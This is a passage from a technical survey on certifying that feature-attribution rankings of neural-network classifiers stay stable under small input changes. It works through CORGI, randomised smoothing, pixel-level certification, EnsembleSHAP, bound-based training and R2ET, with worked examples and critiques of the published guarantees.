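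The same piecewise bounds can cover both the integral and the sum that produced the displayed map, although a certificate for the integral does not automatically cover the sum. If the sum takes one point from each equal piece, the interval for a piece contains both the derivative at that point and the average derivative over the piece. In the example, the limit of 1.43 therefore also holds for the ten-point sum, which reaches it exactly when x₂ is 1.1.

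No published method appears to certify the order of integrated-gradients scores over an input region. Gu and colleagues list integrated gradients among the methods they had not yet addressed. The closest result found is in Wang and Kong's *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024). They average integrated gradients over random points in a ball around the image, then derive a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the averaged map at the original image and the one at any image within a given ℓ2 distance. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a distance of 0.5, the bound was between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on the size of the ball. This allows the map to turn by more than 70 degrees, which is far too much to settle the order of most pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses random noise, but it certifies thresholded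 maps rather than the order of the original scores.

### Class activation maps

A class activation map, or CAM, scores locations in a late layer of the network instead of input pixels. It requires a particular architecture, in which the network averages each output grid of the last convolutional layer to a single number and then applies one linear layer. Write f_k(p) for the output of filter k at location p, and w_k for the linear layer's weight from filter k to the explained class. The map is

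M(p) = Σ_k w_k f_k(p).

With N locations in the grid, the class score is the average of the map, apart from any added constant:

S = (1/N) Σ_p M(p).

The derivative of S with respect to f_k(p) is therefore w_k/N, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows. Multiplying each activation by its derivative and summing over the filters gives M(p)/N. A CAM is thus input times gradient with the last convolutional layer as the input, and the factor 1/N does not change the ranking.

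The derivatives are constants, which is the main advantage over ordinary input times gradient for certification. A program only has to bound the activations, using the forward half of the gradient algorithm, and never multiplies two uncertain quantities.

Grad-CAM applies the same idea to other architectures. It weights each filter by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the filter's grid. These weights can change with the input, so a certificate would need intervals for them as well as for the activations. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also applies a ReLU to the finished map, which sets every negative score to zero and erases the order among those locations.

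### Bounds from signed weights

Gu and colleagues call their algorithm for certifying class activation maps CORGI. It obtains a lower limit l_k(p) and an upper limit u_k(p) for every filter output from CNN-Cert, an existing program for bounding convolutional networks layer by layer. It then combines them according to the sign of each weight:

L(p) = Σ_{w_k>0} w_k l_k(p) + Σ_{w_k<0} w_k u_k(p)

U(p) = Σ_{w_k>0} w_k u_k(p) + Σ_{w_k<0} w_k l_k(p).

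Suppose two filters have weights 2 and −1. At location p, the first filter's output lies between 3 and 4 and the second's between 1 and 2. The lower limit on the map at p is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and the upper limit is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. Using the lower limits of both filters would give 5, which is not a valid lower limit because the second filter's output can rise to 2 while the first's stays at 3. If the first filter's output at location q lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 1, the map there lies between 1 and 3, so p always ranks above q.

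CORGI applies the top-k separation test to these intervals and uses binary search to find the largest radius that passes. It uses the weights of the class predicted for the original image, so the certificate covers only that class's map.

The difference between two locations' scores

M(p) − M(q) = Σ_k w_k (f_k(p) − f_k(q))

is also a weighted sum of activations, so linear bound propagation could bound it directly as a margin. Gu and colleagues did not test their margin certificate based on Lipschitz constants, because they considered the available estimates of those constants too loose or too slow.

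### The traffic-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on a German dataset of more than 50,000 colour images of traffic signs, each 48 × 48 pixels. Their network had four convolutional layers with 8 to 16 filters each and classified about 92% of test images correctly. Its maps had 24 × 24 = 576 locations, of which they certified the top 15.

For one no-entry sign, the certified radius was 0.0009 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack at that radius left all the top 15 in place, while an attack at 0.07 left only three. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the search range suggests, the certified radius is less than a quarter of one grey level, so the certified box around an ordinary 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image.

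They then compared certificates with attacks on 100 images of no-entry signs and 100 of priority-road signs. For each image, they found the smallest radius at which the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues changed the top 15, and divided it by the certified radius. The median ratio was 5.0 for no-entry signs and 4.7 for priority-road signs. These medians exclude eight no-entry images and one priority-road image for which the attack needed an unusually large radius. Including them would presumably raise the medians only slightly, since there are so few. Tests on 100 images from each of five other classes gave similar distributions.

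If the attack radius is a true upper limit, the largest stable radius for a typical image is between one and five times the certified radius. It may not be one, because the attack replaces each ReLU with a softplus and, as Gu and colleagues describe it, uses the softplus network's map. If they also counted the surviving locations on that map, a successful attack would not strictly prove that the original network's top 15 had changed.

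The radius also depends on k. Gu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50 and found that both the certified radius and the attack radius increased with the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th scores. They suggest choosing k where this gap is large. Each certificate is valid for any k the user picks, but a radius for the most favourable k gives little information about the rest of the ranking. In a test on one image, allowing the original top k to fall slightly below rank k increased the certified radius considerably at first, but the gains then levelled off.

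CORGI took about a minute per image, even for this small network. Gu and colleagues attribute the limited accuracy of the certificates mainly to the lack of fast, tight bounds for large convolutional networks. They say the method does not yet scale to the networks and image resolutions used in autonomous vehicles.

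## Certificates for rankings averaged over random noise

Randomised smoothing certifies the average of the attribution over many noisy copies of the input. Estimating that average only requires running the attribution method on each copy, so randomised smoothing works for networks of any structure and, unlike CORGI, does not need bounds on every layer. Levine and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier in 2019.

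### Why averaging limits change

Let g_i(x) be an attribution score between 0 and 1. The averaged score is

h_i(x) = E[g_i(x + noise)],

where the noise in each input value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Moving the input a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the distance is small compared with s, the old and new clouds mostly coincide, so the average can't change much.

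Suppose g_i jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat border. Its average over the noise is Φ(t/s), where t is the distance of x beyond the border and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average rises smoothly through 0.5 at the border, with a slope of at most about 0.4/s.

No other score between 0 and 1 can change faster from the same starting average. To lose as much as possible when the input moves, a score must put its high values on the noisy copies that the move makes rarest. Those are the copies farthest back along the direction of travel, and a score that is 1 on them and 0 elsewhere is a step with a flat border. So if the averaged score is p at x, then at any input within ℓ2 distance r it lies between

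Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s).

Levine and colleagues obtained this by extending a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for classifiers. Their certificate for a pair of features follows directly. If

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_i(x)) − 2r/s) ≥ h_j(x),

then feature i ranks no lower than feature j at every input within distance r. The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises.

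For example, if h_i = 0.9 and r/s = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting 0.2 gives 1.08, and Φ(1.08) is about 0.86. Feature i therefore stays at least as high as every feature that starts at 0.86 or lower. In the worst case, feature i falls to 0.88 and a feature that started at 0.86 rises to 0.88.

Solving for r gives the certified radius of a pair,

r = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(h_i) − Φ⁻¹(h_j)).

For scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.64s. This test is a form of interval separation. A pairwise margin test would instead rescale the difference between the two scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the same theorem. That gives a radius of only 0.52s in this case, and never a larger one than the formula above.

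### Overlap of the top K

To certify that at least i of the top K features remain, Levine and colleagues use the test to check whether the floor for the averaged score ranked i is at least as high as the score ranked 2K − i. If it is, every feature in the original top i stays above every feature that started at rank 2K − i or lower, which guarantees the overlap by the argument given earlier for 700 of the top 1,000 pixels.

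The condition could use rank 2K − i + 1, one place lower than the published condition does, and still be sufficient. If no feature at that rank or below enters the new top K, at most K − i new features can enter it, so at least i of the original top K remain.

The difference matters when i equals K, because the published condition then compares the lower bound on the Kth score with the Kth score itself. At any positive radius, the bound is below the score unless the score is exactly 0 or 1. Comparing the bound with the score ranked K + 1 instead makes it possible to certify that the top-K set is unchanged.

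### The cost of sampling

Software can't compute the averages exactly, so it estimates them from q noisy copies. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one feature misses the true average by c or more with probability at most 2e^(−2qc²). Adding up this probability over n features and setting the total to 1 − p gives

c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q ).

With probability at least p, every estimate is then within c of its true average. For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image and 95% confidence, c is 0.395 with 50 samples and 0.031 with 8,192. The number of features has little effect because c depends on it only through a logarithm, and even for a single feature c would be 0.19 with 50 samples.

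The test subtracts c twice, once from the higher score before computing the floor and once from the floor itself. In the example with a score of 0.9 and r/s = 0.1, the floor drops from 0.86 to 0.79 with 8,192 samples, and to 0.03 with 50.

The confidence level applies to all inputs in the ball at once. However, the guarantee compares the estimated map at x with the true averaged map at the other input, so an estimated map at that input needs its own correction. If x is itself a clean image altered by up to r, its estimated map still has the certified overlap with the clean image's true averaged map.

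### SmoothGrad and its sparsified form

Averaging saliency maps over noise was already popular when Levine and colleagues began their work. SmoothGrad, introduced in 2017, averages the signed gradients of noisy copies of the input and usually takes absolute values afterwards. One variant averages squared gradients instead. The theorem needs scores between 0 and 1, so Levine and colleagues took the absolute values of each copy's map and divided them by the largest before averaging.

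The resulting certificates guaranteed almost nothing. With the recommended 50 samples, a certificate requires a gap of at least 0.79 between two scores on a scale that ends at 1. Even with 8,192 samples, the best certificate for the squared version guaranteed only 0.023% of the top K.

The likely cause is dividing by the largest entry. If one pixel's gradient is a hundred times the typical value, dividing by it leaves most scores near 0.01, and the differences between them are much smaller than the sampling correction. Squaring the gradients makes this worse.

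Sparsified SmoothGrad avoids the problem by discarding the gradients' sizes. In each noisy copy, it gives a score of 1 to the largest gradients, for example the top 10%, and 0 to the rest. A feature's average is then the share of copies in which it reaches the top 10%, so a consistently important feature scores near 1 however large the other gradients are. Results from a relaxed version support the explanation above. This version also sets everything below the top 10% to 0, but scales the remaining gradients instead of setting them all to 1. Its certificates were nearly vacuous until Levine and colleagues clipped the top 1% to a score of 1, after which they were almost as good as those of the fully sparsified version.

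The scores of the sparsified map always add up to 10% of the number of features, which limits how many can be high. If a feature's median rank over the noisy copies is in the top 10%, its averaged score is at least 0.5. When r is small compared with s and the sample is large, the certified lower bound on this score is also close to 0.5. Fewer than 20% of the features can score above 0.5, so the feature is certain to stay in about the top 20% of the averaged map. With r/s = 0.1 and 8,192 samples, the lower bound drops to 0.36 and the guarantee weakens to the top 28%.

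Sparsifying can also change the ranking. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 10 in 40% of the copies and 0 in the rest, while a second has a gradient of 2 in 60% and 1 in the rest. Their average gradients are 4 and 1.6, so the first ranks higher under SmoothGrad. If the cutoff for the top 10% lies between 1 and 2, their sparsified scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second ranks higher.

In 2019, Levine and colleagues tested the method on 64 ImageNet images and a standard ResNet-50, with K set to 20% of the input values. They reported useful overlap guarantees for at least 60% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The network was much larger than those used before, but the radius is small. If each changed value in an 8-bit image shifts by one grey level, the radius covers changes to at most 58 of the 150,528 values.

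They also attacked the maps of CIFAR-10 images. The relaxed sparsified maps kept significantly more of their top pixels than ordinary SmoothGrad maps, but only about as many as the squared version, whose certificates had been negligible. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave a tighter bound for the top-K overlap, according to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*.

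### Averaging over a ball

Wang and Kong average over points drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball instead of Gaussian noise. The balls around two nearby inputs overlap, and only the parts they don't share can change the average. Let V be the volume of one ball and U the total volume that lies in exactly one of the two. If no attribution map is longer than M, the averaged map h can move by at most MU/V. From this they derive the bound on the cosine between the two averaged maps,

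cos ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + (MU/V)²).

This formula is correct only if the worst change is perpendicular to the original map. A change that points partly backwards turns the map further, and the theorem as stated fails in a network with one input,

f(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 1),

whose slope is 1 below x = 1 and −1 above. With a ball of radius 1, the averaged slope is 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 1.5. The cosine is therefore −1, although the formula gives a lower bound of 0.55.

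The limit on how far the averaged map can move is valid, but it is too loose for ImageNet. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share almost none of their volume, so the averaged map could move by nearly 2M. The map's length is at most M, so a change that large could reverse it. The bounds of 0.26 to 0.30 quoted earlier for ImageNet are therefore unproven. In Wang and Kong's MNIST tests, none of the 200,000 attacked images in each setting violated the formula, so it may often hold in practice.

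Noise from a ball of radius 3.5 amounts to only about 0.009 per input value, even though the radius is seven times the perturbation of 0.5. Gaussian noise that weak would also certify almost nothing at a distance of 0.5.

### Certifying individual pixels

An overlap guarantee is a single number for the whole image and doesn't show which pixels are stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify each pixel separately by treating the attribution map as a segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They label a pixel "important" if its attribution is in the top K% and "unimportant" otherwise, then apply an existing smoothing method for segmentation networks.

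The method runs the attribution on 100 noisy copies of the input and counts how often each pixel gets each label. If it can show with 99.9% confidence that one label has a probability above 0.75, it certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains. The certified radius is s·Φ⁻¹(0.75), where s is the noise level. The paper uses s = 0.15, which gives a radius of about 0.10.

At the edge of that radius, the label's probability can fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The proof therefore guarantees that the label holds in a majority of noisy copies of the new image. Anani and colleagues describe a certified pixel as one that stays in the top K% of all perturbed attributions with high probability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. The pixel could still drop out of the top K% in the unsmoothed map of a nearby image, or in the maps of almost half of that image's noisy copies.

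These labels also imply a partial ranking. If one pixel is certified as important and another as unimportant for the same K, the first has the higher averaged score throughout the ball. Anani and colleagues repeat the calculation for K = 5, 10, 25 and 50 and overlay the resulting tiers in one picture, but this does not order the pixels within a tier. Fewer than 2K% of the pixels can be important in more than half the copies, so a pixel certified as important for K = 10 is always in the top 20% of the averaged map, but not necessarily in the top 10%.

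They tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images:

- Five methods that work backward from the output: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, input times gradient, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules.
- Five that weight internal activations: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
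- Two that hide parts of the image: occlusion, which slides a mask across it, and RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the network's output.

The five models were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which was not tested with LRP or CAM. Each method produced one map at the input and another at the final spatial layer, with the second enlarged to the size of the image.

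At the input of ResNet-18, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The other backward methods had almost no certified pixels. Most methods had higher shares at the final layer, where the maps are coarser. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares there, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every noisy copy.

The share of certified pixels is hard to interpret without knowing K, because it counts pixels certified as unimportant as well as those certified as important. For K = 10, a method that ranked pixels at random would put each one outside the top 10% in 90% of the noisy copies. With enough samples, every pixel would be certified as unimportant, and the method would score 100%.

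The number of samples also limits the radius. Raising the probability threshold to 0.95 would increase the radius to about 0.25, but no method certified any pixels at that threshold. This was unavoidable with 100 samples, even if a pixel got the same label in all of them. A label with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, and 99.9% confidence allows at most 0.1%.

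To test localisation, Anani and colleagues joined four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explained one of the classes. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in the correct quarter, so random placement gives 25%. With K = 10, LRP, RISE and occlusion scored nearly perfectly on ResNet-18. At the final layer, CAM and Grad-CAM did too, while plain gradients and guided backpropagation scored close to random, even though a high share of their pixels was certified. The score ignores pixels on which the certification abstains, so an attribution method can score well with very few certified pixels. For example, plain gradients had the best score of the backward methods at the input, where almost none of their pixels were certified.

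Anani and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the pixels certified as important, starting with the smallest K, and measuring the network's confidence in the original class. At the input, confidence dropped most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. But LRP and RISE also had the most certified pixels there, so their tests probably deleted more of the image. At the final layer, one deletion changed the prediction for most methods, including the two with grid patterns. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network whether or not those pixels were relevant.

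### When an attacker alters a few features

Gaussian smoothing covers small changes to every input value, but an attacker who replaces a few words of a text makes large changes to a few features. The attacker often wants to alter the prediction without drawing attention to the replaced words. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) certifies that an explanation will reveal some of those words.

Wang and Jia's method explains a classifier that repeatedly hides all but k of the d features at random, predicts a class from the rest, and outputs the class with the most votes. A feature's score for the winning class is the fraction of all votes that went to that class with the feature visible, divided by k. Wang and Jia prove that these scores rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of the voting classifier, which take much more computation.

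Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each vote uses 4 of them, and the predicted class wins 60% to 40%. If the losing class's support is spread evenly, each word's score for that class is 0.02. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the votes that include it, and must switch at least 10% of all votes to change the prediction. This raises the altered word's score for the new class by at least 0.10/4 = 0.025, to 0.045. Any other word can gain only from votes it shares with the altered word, which are about 3.2% of all votes, so its score can rise by at most 0.008, to 0.028. The altered word therefore ranks first in the explanation of the new prediction.

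The general theorem gives a lower bound on how many altered features appear among the top e features reported after a successful attack. For images, Wang and Jia treat patches of 14 × 14 pixels as features and report the top 5%. The table gives the average share of altered patches guaranteed to appear in that top 5%.

| Dataset | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|
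| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These percentages can't be compared with the share of certified pixels in the previous tests. A ranking certificate requires the explanation to stay the same, whereas EnsembleSHAP requires it to change in a way that reveals the attack and doesn't constrain the order of the other features. Without any attack, the voting classifier was 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet-100, which is lower than a typical modern network.

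*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) also smooths by hiding features, but certifies a selected group instead of a ranking. Its guarantee concerns whether the group keeps its explanatory power when other features are added.

### The averaged ranking and the network's own gradient

The two-neuron network from the first section has a gradient of (2, 1) when x₂ is below 1 and (2, 4) when x₂ is above 1. With noise of s = 0.2, the averaged gradient at (1, 0.5) is (2, 1.02). No derivative of this network exceeds 4, so dividing by 4 gives scores of 0.5 and 0.255. The formula for a pair then gives a certified radius of 0.066.

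The averaged ranking is stable up to a distance of about 0.41. The theorem certifies only a sixth of this because it uses no information about the network except the range of the scores. Checking when the neurons switch gave a radius of 0.5 for the plain gradient at the same point, with no sampling error. Increasing the noise to s = 0.5 raises the certified radius only to 0.082, because the averaged scores move closer together as the noise increases.

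For a large network, smoothing usually does better, since bound propagation may give no useful result at all. But smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Levine and colleagues needed 8,192 gradients per image, and each RISE map in the pixel-level tests used 6,000 masks, so 100 noisy copies required 600,000 runs of the network.

The certificate also applies only to the averaged ranking, which can differ from the ranking from the plain gradient. For example, at (1, 0.95) the plain gradient is (2, 1), so feature 1 ranks first. With s = 0.2, the averaged gradient at the same point is (2, 2.2), so feature 2 ranks first.

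### Whether a smoothed map explains better

The averaged ranking can be more useful than the plain gradient's ranking, depending on the size and direction of the changes the reader cares about. At (1, 0.95), raising x₂ by 0.2 raises the output by 0.65, while raising x₁ by 0.2 raises it by 0.4. The plain gradient does not reflect this because the second neuron is off at that point. But lowering x₂ by 0.2 changes the output by 0.2, while lowering x₁ by the same amount changes it by 0.4.

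Averaging also has a mathematical justification, because the average of the signed gradient over noise is exactly the gradient of the averaged class score. So if the deployed classifier averages its class scores over the same noise, signed SmoothGrad is its true gradient. This argument does not apply to the certified maps of Levine and colleagues, which take absolute values or keep only the largest gradients before averaging. For example, if a pixel's derivative is 5 in half the noisy copies and −5 in the other half, its signed average is 0, but its average absolute value is 5.

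The evidence that smoothing or certification improves explanations is modest. Wang and Kong measured localisation on 5,000 ImageNet images with the same kind of image grid. Integrated gradients scored 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 when averaged over a ball and 0.411 with Gaussian noise. In the pixel-level tests on ResNet-18, the backward methods' certified maps at the input localised better than their original maps. Anani and colleagues suggest this is because certification removes unstable pixels in the wrong quarters of the grid. At the final layer, localisation improved only for RISE.

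Smoothing does not always make rankings more stable under attack. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Wang and Kong found that smoothing raised the top-k overlap of integrated gradients from 47% to 53%. For two of the three networks trained to be robust, it lowered the overlap, from 71% to 67% and from 68% to 65%. For the third, the overlap rose from 84.0% to 84.6%.

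## Why certified regions are small and how training enlarges them

Most regions certified so far allow only tiny changes to an image, such as CORGI's radius of 0.0009 for one no-entry sign. A certificate may fail beyond such a radius because the order really changes, the two scores were almost equal to begin with, or the bounds are loose.

### Three causes of failure

Let g be the margin between two features at the explained input, and let V be the largest drop in that margin anywhere in the region. Let s be the slack, which is how far the computed lower bound falls below the true minimum. The computed bound on the margin is then

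g − V − s,

and the certificate fails if this is zero or negative.

For the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5) and a radius of 0.51, g is 1 and V is 3, because the margin drops from 1 to −2 where the second neuron turns on. Since the margin actually becomes negative, no better bound could certify the ranking at this radius. For features 1 and 2 of the three-input network at radius 0.1, g is 1 and V is 0, but separation gives a bound of −1. So s is 2, and certification fails only because of slack. When two features are nearly tied, g is small, so even a tiny drop or a tiny amount of slack can cancel it.

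The starting gap g can be read directly from the computed scores. If an attack finds a reversed pair, and the reversal holds when the scores are recomputed on the original network, then V is at least g. The attack has to target the ranking rather than the overall distance between explanations. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues attacked a network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. An attack that maximised the distance between explanations left 99.7% of the top eight features in place, but one that reduced the gaps between features left only 84.2%. A researcher who ran only the first attack could blame loose bounds for a failed certification when the ranking can in fact change.

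If certification fails but no attack succeeds, tighter bounds can show how much of the failure comes from loose bounds. Branch and bound, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies to verified explanations, tightens bounds gradually by splitting the problem into cases. For a ranking, a case whose margin bound stays negative is also a good target for the next attack. CORGI's typical attack radius was about five times its certified radius, and between the two radii it is unknown whether certification fails because the bounds are loose or because the ranking can change.

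### Depth, unstable neurons and the number of features

Depth mainly increases slack, because each layer's bounds start from the loose bounds of the layer before. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the matrix of second derivatives, H, that shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose a softplus network has L layers and every weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of w, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their bound becomes

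‖H‖ ≤ (β/4)·(w^(L+1) + w^(L+2) + … + w^(2L)).

For w = 2, the sum in brackets is 24 with two layers, 480 with four and 130,560 with eight. If the gap stayed the same, a radius computed by dividing the gap by this bound would be 5,440 times smaller for eight layers than for two. The true curvature may grow far more slowly than the bound. Depth can also cause more real reorderings, because later neurons add their own kinks.

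Unstable neurons contribute to both V and s. Every real reordering of a ReLU network's gradient ranking involves at least one of them, and interval propagation adds slack by allowing combinations of their states that never occur. Splitting into cases by neuron state removes some of this slack, but 20 unstable neurons can produce about a million cases.

More features mean more near-ties. If 150,528 scores were spread at random between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would be about 0.000007 apart on average. The closest pair would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ apart, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve over most of that range. Certifying a complete order would be hopeless even with exact bounds. A top-k certificate avoids most of these ties, but it still depends on the gap between the kth and (k+1)th scores.

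The number of features also affects the bounds. At a fixed ℓ∞ radius, perturbing more inputs can move each pre-activation further, so more neurons become unstable.

### Training with a bound on the gradient

Training can change the network so that its gradient varies less and is easier to bound. Wicker and colleagues do this by adding their interval bounds to the training loss. For each feature i, they define δ_i as the largest value of its derivative over the region minus the smallest. Their forward and backward interval passes give an upper limit on every δ_i, and the new loss is

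ordinary loss + α·(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ),

where each δ_i stands for its computed limit and α controls the strength of the penalty. For the class score of the three-input network in the box of radius 0.1, the limits are 2, 2 and 0, so the penalty is 4α. It reaches zero only if the limits show a constant gradient throughout the region.

The same calculation covers changes to the network itself. Each weight W can take any value from W − γ|W| to W + γ|W|, so γ = 0.025 allows every weight to change by up to 2.5%. The calculation then has to multiply intervals of weights by intervals of values. Wicker and colleagues use a formula based on the centres and widths of the two intervals, because it is easier to differentiate during training than a comparison of endpoint products. The formula can overestimate the range even when neither interval is centred at zero, a case in which they describe it as exact.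 For [1, 3] × [1, 3], the true range is 1 to 9, but the formula gives −1 to 9. This bound is still sound, but it doesn't show that the product is positive, which matters when a ranking proof depends on the sign.

One can rule out an attack that aims for a particular explanation by finding the point in the box of possible gradients that is closest to the attacker's target. If the distance between them exceeds a chosen threshold, no input in the region can produce the target.

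Experiments with the method covered six datasets. The tabular networks had two layers of 256 neurons, and the convolutional networks had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. For the images, the attacker's targets were 20 attribution maps, each with all the importance in a five-by-five patch near a corner.

| Dataset | Task | Loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | High or low income | None |
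| German Credit | Good or bad credit rating | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 2% per 0.01 of training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells | 20% |

For fully connected MNIST networks, they certified that no image with pixel values from 0 to 1 could move the explanation into any of the target corners. Training has presumably made these networks nearly flat or nearly linear, since the guarantee covers every possible image. On the medical images, they trained with an input radius of 0.01 and tested at 0.025, and only their own training method gave more than trivial certified rates. According to one caption, the share of certified inputs rose from 0% to 73% with a 20% loss of accuracy. The caption names DermaMNIST, but the loss matches the value given for BloodMNIST.

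Wicker and colleagues say that only their training method produced certificates on all six datasets. In additional tests on MNIST and PneumoniaMNIST with smaller radii, a penalty on the size of the gradient also produced some certificates. Their training method does not scale to networks such as VGG-16, for which they expect the bounds to be too loose.

### From a bounded change to an order

Wicker and colleagues' bound limits how much each score can change, and an order also depends on how far apart the scores start. If feature i starts g above feature j, the bound proves their order when

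g > δ_i + δ_j.

A smaller δ does not certify more of the ranking if the gaps between attributions shrink by the same factor. For example, multiplying all the class scores by 0.01 makes every δ of the class-score gradient, and every gap, a hundred times smaller. On PneumoniaMNIST, the average δ was 10.199 after ordinary training and 0.026 after training for certified predictions, and Wicker and colleagues' own training reduced it by roughly another factor of 100. These figures don't show how many pairs of pixels keep their order, because that also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

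Another of their tests divides the length of the worst possible explanation by the length of the original and accepts ratios up to 2. An explanation that changes from (1, 0.9) to (1, 1.6) has a ratio of 1.4, so it passes even though the two features swap ranks.

The penalty can also discourage harmless changes. In the three-input network, it pushes training to weaken the second neuron, even though that neuron adds the same amount to the first two derivatives and never reverses their order. A loss designed for rankings could instead penalise pairs whose margin has a low or negative lower bound.

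### R2ET

R2ET, short for Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness, includes the gaps in the training loss. Chen and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They define the ranking thickness of a pair as its average margin near the explained input x. For each nearby input x′, they average the margin along the straight line from x to x′, and then average over a chosen distribution of x′:

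Θ_ij = E[∫₀¹ m_ij(x + t(x′ − x)) dt].

This replaces their 2022 measure, the probability that the two features stay in the same order, which is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps. Top-k thickness is the mean of the new measure over all pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside.

Computing thickness for every training example would require many gradients, so R2ET uses a cheaper loss,

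ordinary loss − λ₁·Σ m_ij(x) + λ₂·‖H(x)‖.

The first added term rewards large gaps between the top k features and the rest. The second penalises curvature, estimated from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. Together they add two backward passes to each training step. R2ET doesn't require a known correct ranking. When it trains a network from scratch, it uses the ranking from the previous step as the ranking to preserve.

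The table shows the average percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after an attack on the ranking. The value of k is 8 for the first three datasets and 50 for the others. The ADHD and BP datasets contain pairs of brain networks.

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary training | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | Gap term only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
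| Bank | 18 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 16 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 6,555 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 3,240 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

R2ET outperformed ordinary training on every dataset in the table except Bank, but its advantage over simpler methods is less consistent. The gap term alone was better on Adult and Bank, and softplus was better on COMPAS. On MNIST, the curvature penalty alone did almost as well. The curvature result for BP comes from a model that classified about 4% worse than the others. Chen and colleagues recommend the gap term alone for data with few features and both terms for data with many. The percentages for datasets with few features look higher partly because two random sets of 8 out of 16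 features share half their members on average.

In R2ET models for COMPAS, thickness measured at adversarial inputs had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attack needed to reverse the first pair, compared with 0.06 for the size of H. The high correlation is less surprising because the inputs were adversarial. With random Gaussian inputs, it was 0.31.

### What R2ET's certified guarantee assumes

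Chen and colleagues say that R2ET has a certified guarantee against all attacks. Their theorem states that the full ranking stays the same for any input change of ℓ2 size up to the smallest value, over all pairs, of

m_ij(x) / max ‖H_i − H_j‖,

where H_i is the gradient of feature i's score and the maximum covers the surrounding ball. This is the gap divided by its fastest rate of change, as in the earlier smooth example. The theorem would hold for any smooth network, however it was trained.

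The formula requires scores that change continuously, but the gradients of ReLU networks do not. At (1, 0.5) in the two-neuron network, the margin is 1 and all the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Dividing 1 by 0 implies an unlimited radius, but the ranking reverses just beyond a distance of 0.5. Chen and colleagues use a ReLU network as their baseline, so a user would have to replace the ReLUs with a smooth activation or prove that no neuron switches before applying the formula.

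A user would also need a sound upper bound on the curvature difference throughout the ball. R2ET only lowers an estimate of the curvature at the training examples, which does not limit the curvature nearby or around a new input. The percentages in the table come from attacks, so they do not certify a radius for any input. For a softplus network, bound propagation on the second derivatives could in principle provide the required upper bound.

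The theorem's proof uses signed scores, but the experiments rank absolute gradients for both the tabular data and the images. The proof therefore doesn't cover the rankings that people see, which need their own certificate.

The regulariser also does not optimise the certified radius directly. In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues tried to train on the ratio of gap to curvature, but the training hardly converged. They use separate terms instead, motivated by a lower bound on thickness whose proof relies on a linear approximation. That bound can fail too. If x′ is (1, 1.5) in the two-neuron example, the margin is 1 along the first half of the line and −2 along the second, so the thickness is −0.5, but the lower bound is 1 because the curvature at (1, 0.5) is zero.

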